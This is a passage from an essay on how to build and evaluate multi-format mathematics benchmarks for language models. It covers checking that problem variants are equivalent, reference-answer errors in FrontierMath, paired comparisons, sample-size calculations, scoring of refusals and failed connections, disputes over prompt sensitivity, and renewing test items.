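Golikov and colleagues have the strictest check on equivalence. They wrote a program to reverse each of their changes and confirmed that it restored the original text exactly. The model could still receive a damaged problem, because reversing LaTeX can put a backslash directly before the letter b, which some software reads as a backspace, silently deleting the preceding character. They added spaces to prevent this and made the same edits to the plain versions to keep the comparison fair.

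Changes in meaning are harder to check with a program. Lean can confirm that a formal statement is well formed, but not that it means what the author intended. For example, Lean's library defines division by zero to give zero, so 1/0 = 0 is true there. A translation that doesn't exclude zero as a divisor may therefore compile and still differ from the textbook theorem. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of 200 advanced problems in Lean, describes mistranslated statements as a common problem in formal benchmarks.

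Yuan and colleagues used several checks for this reason. A language model drafted each Lean statement and revised it until it compiled. Another model and an expert then compared its meaning with the original, and a second expert reviewed the result. They also tested models on misleading statements that compile, and the models often misjudged what Lean would accept. So it makes sense to let the compiler check whether Lean accepts a statement, and to have people and models compare meanings.

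None of these checks guarantees equal difficulty. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* states that all three versions of a problem share the same solution path, but its example needs one operation in Euclidean form and 19 in vector form. Step counts and students' results can reveal such differences. Any new numbers in a variant also need to be about as large as the old ones.

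Another useful control is to write new problems in all the formats at once, because a format gap on problems that no model has seen can't come from memory of the original wording.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems

The original problems need checking too. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. The model being tested can run code and submits a short program that returns its final answer.

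In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had finished checking, the June 12 update addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty items had made the models look weaker than they were. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

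A short formula shows how this happens. Let f be the share of faulty problems, a the model's accuracy on sound problems, and g its chance of matching the reference answer on a faulty one. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × g

With f = 42%, a = 87% and g = 0, the measured accuracy is about 50%. This is the worst case, since a model can often still match the reference answer when the fault is small. But careful solvers may lose the most. In one public sample problem, several models correctly answered the question as printed, which differed from the one the author meant to ask.

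Faulty items can shrink a measured format gap or create a false one. If a problem has a wrong reference answer, a model will usually fail it in every format, so the problem can't contribute to the gap. If 42% of problems had this fault, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6. If the fault exists only in the variant, the test shows a gap that format didn't cause.

Checking only the problems that models fail finds reference answers that deny credit for correct work, but misses those that give credit for incorrect work. GSM-Symbolic rechecked variants that hardly any model had solved, but a sample of the other variants and the original problems also needs rechecking.

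In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue that human reviewers can't reliably catch hidden assumptions and brittle marking rules in complex benchmarks. They built an AI system to examine each task individually. Epoch AI now also runs Benchmark Reviews, a programme that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

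### Pairing the problems and rerunning the original

Using the same problems in every format makes a comparison more precise. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.4 points lower in vector form than in Euclidean form. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 157 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 24 points. With the paired results, it is about 7 to 20. Hard problems tend to be hard in both formats, and pairing removes this shared variation from the comparison.

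The comparison has to include every problem, even those the model failed in the original format. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in any format. If a researcher retests only the problems the model solved in the original format, accuracy will fall from 100% to 80% even though the new format had no effect.

A rerun in the original format shows how much of the movement is ordinary randomness. Two evaluations of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest FrontierMath problems illustrate the scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* article reports that the model solved 6 of 48 problems both times, but 8 problems in total. It must have solved four problems in both runs and two more in each run alone. The result changed on 4 of the 48 problems, or 8%, although the score stayed exactly the same. (One run used the web app and the other used Epoch AI's own software, so the setup could account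 for some of the difference.)

If a new format changes the result on 12% of problems and a rerun of the old format changes it on 8%, most of the changes would probably have happened without the new format. Among the seven suites, the Robust Reasoning Benchmark and part of VAR-MATH have enough repeated runs for this comparison. GeoRepEval sent each prompt only once.

### How many problems are enough?

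Suppose a new format lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points and changes the result on 12% of the problems. In a test with 200 problems, the model then fails 16 (8%) that it solved in the old format and solves 8 (4%) that it had failed.

Write Δ for the fall in accuracy, d for the share of problems with a changed result, and n for the number of problems. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall is

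Δ ± 1.96 × √((d − Δ²)/n)

With Δ = 0.04, d = 0.12 and n = 200, the margin is about 4.8 points. The interval runs from a gain of almost 1 point to a fall of almost 9, so the result is consistent with the format making no difference. Even if the true fall is 4 points, a test of this size would find a statistically significant fall less than 40% of the time.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. The number of problems needed is roughly

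n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. In the example, this gives 7.84 × 0.1184/0.0016, or about 580 problems. Detecting a fall of only 2 points, with the same 12% of changed results, would take about 2,300.

The assumed 12% is realistic, since GPT-5.2's result changed on 17 of 158 geometry problems (11%) between Euclidean and vector form, and Claude Haiku 4.5's changed on 29 of 157 (18%). By the same formula, a single AIME year with 30 problems would have a margin of about 12 points. Most of the suites are therefore too small to measure the modest gaps expected from a strong model.

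Several runs per problem can make up for part of the shortage. Let r be the share of problems whose result changes when the model repeats the same format, and k the number of runs in each format. If both formats are equally noisy, d − Δ² in the two formulas becomes

d − Δ² − r + r/k

With r = 8% and eight runs, this falls from 0.1184 to 0.0484. The margin for 200 problems shrinks from 4.8 to about 3 points, and reaching 80% power takes about 240 problems instead of 580. The model has to produce more than three times as many answers in total, but answers are usually easier to get than good problems. Beyond a certain point, extra runs hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems.

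These calculations assume that the problems are independent, but variants of one template are not. A designer with money for 500 items will generally learn more from 500 problems with one variant each than from ten problems with 50 variants each.

### Refusals, lost connections and rejected answers

A zero in the results can result from a mathematical mistake by the model, a refusal, a cut-off answer, a malformed reply, a failed connection or a marking error. A sound test counts these causes separately for each format.

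Technical failures can outnumber correct answers. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, Grok 4 scored 2%, solving one problem out of 48, but connection errors affected 8 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page explains that such problems generally counted as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%. Reporting both 2% and 19% is more honest than dropping the failures, because connections may be more likely to fail on the hardest problems, where models take longest.

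Token limits matter for the same reason. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold after noticing that more and more models were reaching it. If one format makes a model write longer solutions, a tight limit will lower its score on that format even when the mathematics is sound.

A test should also treat invalid replies the same way for every model. The geometry study counts replies that break its format rules as wrong, except for Gemma-2-9B, which produced valid replies for only 110 of the 158 problems. For that model, the study leaves out the other 48. Gemma-2-9B solved 34 problems in Euclidean form, which is 31% of the valid replies but only 22% of all the problems, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with other models' scores.

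If a test keeps the models' full answers, its staff can fix a marking error by marking those answers again, but an error in a problem means correcting it and running models again. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest problems. For one, the marking program was wrong, and five model versions gained credit when staff marked the old answers again. The other problem was itself wrong, so staff corrected it and reran the stronger models. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one version of GPT-5.2 solved it.

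In the geometry study, people reviewed roughly 15% to 20% of the 5,214 direct answers because the program couldn't match values such as 1/2 and 0.5 or parse some expressions with arccosines. Overly strict matching is therefore a less likely cause of the low scores in the direct test. But the review doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all three notations on about 56 problems and got no credit.

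Readers can rarely detect such faults from the published scores. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue that hidden implementation details can by themselves produce the conclusions of tests that alter benchmark questions. They identified five kinds of failure and demonstrated each in their own checks of safety benchmarks. Their examples aren't mathematical, but multi-format tests are implemented in a similar way. Publishing the prompts, raw answers and marking code lets others find the mistakes.

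### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of marking?

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to format is real. Sclar and colleagues produced some of the most striking evidence that it is. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in each prompt. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the sensitivity.

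The layout also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a different layout about 14% of the time. In three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that helped one model often did little for another, so using the same layout for every model doesn't make a comparison fair.

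The spread can never be negative, and it tends to grow as researchers try more layouts. If scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected spread would be about 3 points with ten layouts and 5 with a hundred. Chance variation of this size can't explain a gap of 76 points, but it could account for much of some smaller gaps.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reply that much of this sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark the answers. They tested seven newer models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the requested style of answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the traditional scoring method. The standard deviation was 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, it fell to half a point. (The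 paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates, so it probably means 1.7.)

The ranking of the four open-weight models also became steadier. The average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the way of answering changed along with the marking. The traditional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, as GSM-MC did, while the language-model judge marked an answer that the model had written out. Either the more forgiving marking or the different way of answering could have made the scores more stable.

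Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on the same probability method, so the criticism plausibly applies to their results. The spreads were even larger when they looked at the start of written replies instead, though that method is also rigid. Hua and colleagues used different tasks and newer models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 2023 spread better marking would have removed.

On mathematics, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hua and colleagues included MATH, and their ordinary marking program could recognise equivalent expressions. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96 with both this program and the language-model judge. Rewording the instructions barely affected the overall results with either method.

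Results on individual questions were less stable. People marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates, and only 68% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The other 16 were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues treat the high overall agreement as a sign that templates have minimal impact. That is a fair reading of the averages, but those 16 questions matter to anyone who wants to know whether the model can reliably solve a particular problem.

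The templates also changed only the instructions around each question and not the problem, which is a smaller change than new notation or a new story. A large fall in scores after such a small change is a good reason to check the marking before drawing conclusions about the model. Sclar and colleagues' advice to report a range over plausible formats is sound either way, because a narrow range is informative too.

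### Reporting the mean, the worst format and the all-variants-correct score

A range alone does not show how much the successes overlap. The geometry results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 illustrate why several summary figures should be reported together.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Mean | Worst format | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.9 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
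| GPT-5.2 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 | 46.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have practically equal mean scores. A benchmark with only Euclidean problems would put Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4 points ahead, and one with only vector problems would put GPT-5.2 about 2 points ahead. GPT-5.2 was more consistent, solving more problems in all three forms, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on a wider range, solving 66% of problems in at least one form against 61% for GPT-5.2. These differences amount to only a few problems each, so they describe the results better than they predict future ones.

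The mean score is useful to someone whose problems come in a mixture of formats, although it should give common formats more weight than rare ones. The score on the worst format matters to someone who can't control which format the problems come in. The all-variants-correct score measures how often the model solves every version of a problem in the test.

Chance alone lowers two of these figures. If five formats are equally hard and each score has a random error of about 2 points, the lowest of the five will be roughly 2.3 points below the true accuracy on average. The all-variants-correct score also drops with every added variant. Running the original format the same number of times gives a baseline for both. If a model solves 70% of problems in all five runs of the original format and 66% in all five different formats, only the 4-point difference could come from the format changes.

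Test designers should publish the paired counts with these summaries so that readers can calculate an interval for any pair of formats, as the published geometry counts made possible here. Publishing the result for every problem and run lets readers check more, such as whether a few bad variants caused the whole effect.

### Renewing the variants

Like an ordinary benchmark, a multi-format test becomes less reliable after it is published. Later models may be trained on all of its variants, which can make their scores stable across formats. A small format gap would then no longer be evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar formats.

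Templates make it easy to generate problems with new numbers, but the stories and solution methods stay the same. A model that has trained on thousands of variants may solve the next one without being any better at other problems. New templates, rewordings and source problems take more work to produce but protect better against this. MathArena, for example, replaces its research questions after three months.

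Keeping every item secret prevents outsiders from checking them, as happened with GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant clauses. Epoch AI publishes 12 FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private, and its own review found errors in 42% of the full set. One compromise is to keep the current edition private, let a few outside experts audit it, and publish it in full when the next edition replaces it.

Even with a private test, one company can have more access than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, and other companies' models did not, access might be the reason. With so few problems, only a very large difference would be convincing.

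New editions also need to be compared with the old ones. If scores fall by 5 points after an update, the new problems may simply be harder. Running some of the same models on both editions shows how much the difficulty has changed. After increasing its token limit, Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, which keeps old and new results separate, and reran a selection of recent models.

Using unsolved problems is the strongest protection against leaked solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so there was no published solution for a model to memorise. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%). Such a test is valuable for measuring research ability, but it would be almost no use for measuring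 the effect of format, because a model that solves two problems can lose at most two when the format changes.
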